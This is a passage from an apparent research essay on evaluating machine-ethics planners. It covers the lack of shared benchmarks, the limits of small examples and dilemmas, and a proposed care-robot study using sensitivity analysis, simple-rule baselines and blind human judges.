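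Tolmeijer and colleagues explain why all the outside standards are imperfect. Most people in much of the world once accepted slavery, experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions, and the law permits most everyday lies. A formal proof needs no judges, but it shows only that a system meets its specification, so someone must still show that the specification is right. They add that these problems matter less than they seem to, because people agree about what to do in many ordinary situations. This is a good argument for testing moral machines on ordinary situations first, but most moral planners have been tested on dilemmas, where agreement is weakest.

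Nallur compares ten systems in more detail. Three had user studies, five had simulations and four had neither. Nallur marks six as having downloadable code, including the system by Abel and colleagues, which had a simulation but no user study.

The research on reinforcement learning contains more experiments. Vishwanath and colleagues list 28 papers with empirical results, out of a sample they give as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. Only two used what they call moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart electricity grids and one of financial markets. Researchers generally compared their systems with programs that weren't designed to be ethical, which is a low standard, rather than with other ethical systems. Most of the papers also didn't specify who had decided what counted as right.

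As of 2026, moral planners still do not appear to share a benchmark, a common set of problems with an agreed scoring method. Tolmeijer and colleagues found none in 2020. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that machine ethics had no general or domain-specific benchmarks, and that this severely limited what researchers could conclude about scaling. The review of reinforcement learning also calls benchmarking an open problem, although one paper it covers, Pan and colleagues (2023), introduces the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures trade-offs between reward and ethical behaviour. The recent planners in the insulin study, Makarova and Abbas's work on moral rules in logic, and the simulated rescue vehicle study all use different problems, so nobody can say which method is better.

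### What small examples are good for

Researchers have some good reasons to use small examples. A reader can check them by hand and discover, for instance, that the Burning Room's values are inconsistent. The same mistake might go unnoticed in a model with a million states. Small examples also make moral assumptions visible. Any reader of Cake or Death can see that it may reward killing. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that informal evaluation may be justified when researchers are mainly building a theory.

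A small example can also refute a general claim. Armstrong used an example involving only cakes and deaths to show that some learning agents would avoid moral information, and Ecoffet and Lehman used a trolley problem with three options to expose a fault in one of their voting methods. A method that fails on a problem this simple is unlikely to do better on a larger one.

Success on a small example is much weaker evidence, because researchers choose their own examples. A team whose solver can handle 300 states will write a problem with fewer than 300, and a team whose method needs a list of forbidden states will write a problem in which morality consists of avoiding them. This needn't be dishonest, but success on such a problem is little evidence that the method would work on one somebody else had chosen.

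Nallur reports that engineers see dilemmas as a neutral and objective test, and expects them to keep using dilemmas until somebody offers an alternative. He acknowledges that the choice of dilemmas may reflect the biases of the people who implement them. Dilemmas also have no agreed answer. If a program decides that Hal should steal the insulin, we learn that it can reach a decision, but we can't mark the decision as correct. A set of cases with one obvious answer each would be a more useful test.

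### A stronger study

To test whether a planner could help with the man who refuses his tablets, researchers could first ask three teams to write separate models from the same account of the case, before any team knew which solver would be used. If two of the resulting robots kept his refusal secret and the third told his daughter, the decision would depend on who wrote the model, even if the solver were exact.

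Disagreement of this kind is likely. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist decide which ethical theory each system used, and after several rounds the three still couldn't agree on four papers. The researchers also asked 45 authors to check the classifications. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or additional citations, though most of these were minor.

The researchers could then solve versions of each model with five, ten, fifteen and more yes-or-no facts, on the same computer, until the solver failed. At the smallest sizes, they could compare the approximate solver with an exact one to measure how much value the approximation lost. The larger versions would show how quickly solving time grew and whether the planner began to miss rare harms. The size at which the solver failed would be one of the most useful results, and researchers seldom publish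 it.

They would also need to vary the moral values. After one alarm, the care robot's best choice is to look in on the man if the penalty is 12 for looking and 30 for a needless ambulance. Suppose people would set the first penalty at 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24, and the second at 15, 30, 45 or 60. The robot should look in for 16 of the 20 combinations and call an ambulance for the other four. The recommendation is therefore fairly robust, except where people mind the intrusion a lot or the needless ambulance very little.

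Some recommendations are more easily reversed. In another example from *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, the best decision is to kill a car's passenger, scored at −30, rather than everyone else involved, scored at −50. Anyone who valued the passenger's life at more than 50 would get the opposite answer. Nallur similarly notes that a single typing mistake could reverse the priorities of a robot programmed with Asimov's laws.

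A planner should also have to beat a simple rule. Over one sensor reading, the care robot's planner has an expected value of about −4.2, compared with −10 for a robot that always leaves the man alone. But the rule "after an alarm, look; otherwise, leave him alone" also scores about −4.2, because the planner recommends exactly the same actions. The planner is worth its extra complexity only in situations where it and the rule would choose different actions, such as after several conflicting readings, and the study should include enough of these to measure the difference.

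People outside the team should judge the decisions. Residents, relatives and nurses could read a description of what happened and what the robot did, without knowing whether the decision came from the planner, the simple rule or an experienced carer. The cases should include ordinary evenings as well as dilemmas. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend building test sets with experts in each domain, using typical tasks and answers that the experts agree on. Where the judges disagree, the researchers should publish the disagreement instead of counting the majority's answer as correct.

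The judges would need to see more than single decisions, because a robot can do the right thing for a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. To detect bad reasons, the researchers could change an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the man's pyjamas, and check that the decision stays the same. They could also change a relevant one, such as whether the tablets make him dizzy, and check that the robot takes it into account.

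If the judges found no serious mistakes in 200 representative cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.5%. The judges should also be free to reject every action on the planner's list. If they often did, the researchers would know that the model was missing an option, a gap the planner could not have found by itself.
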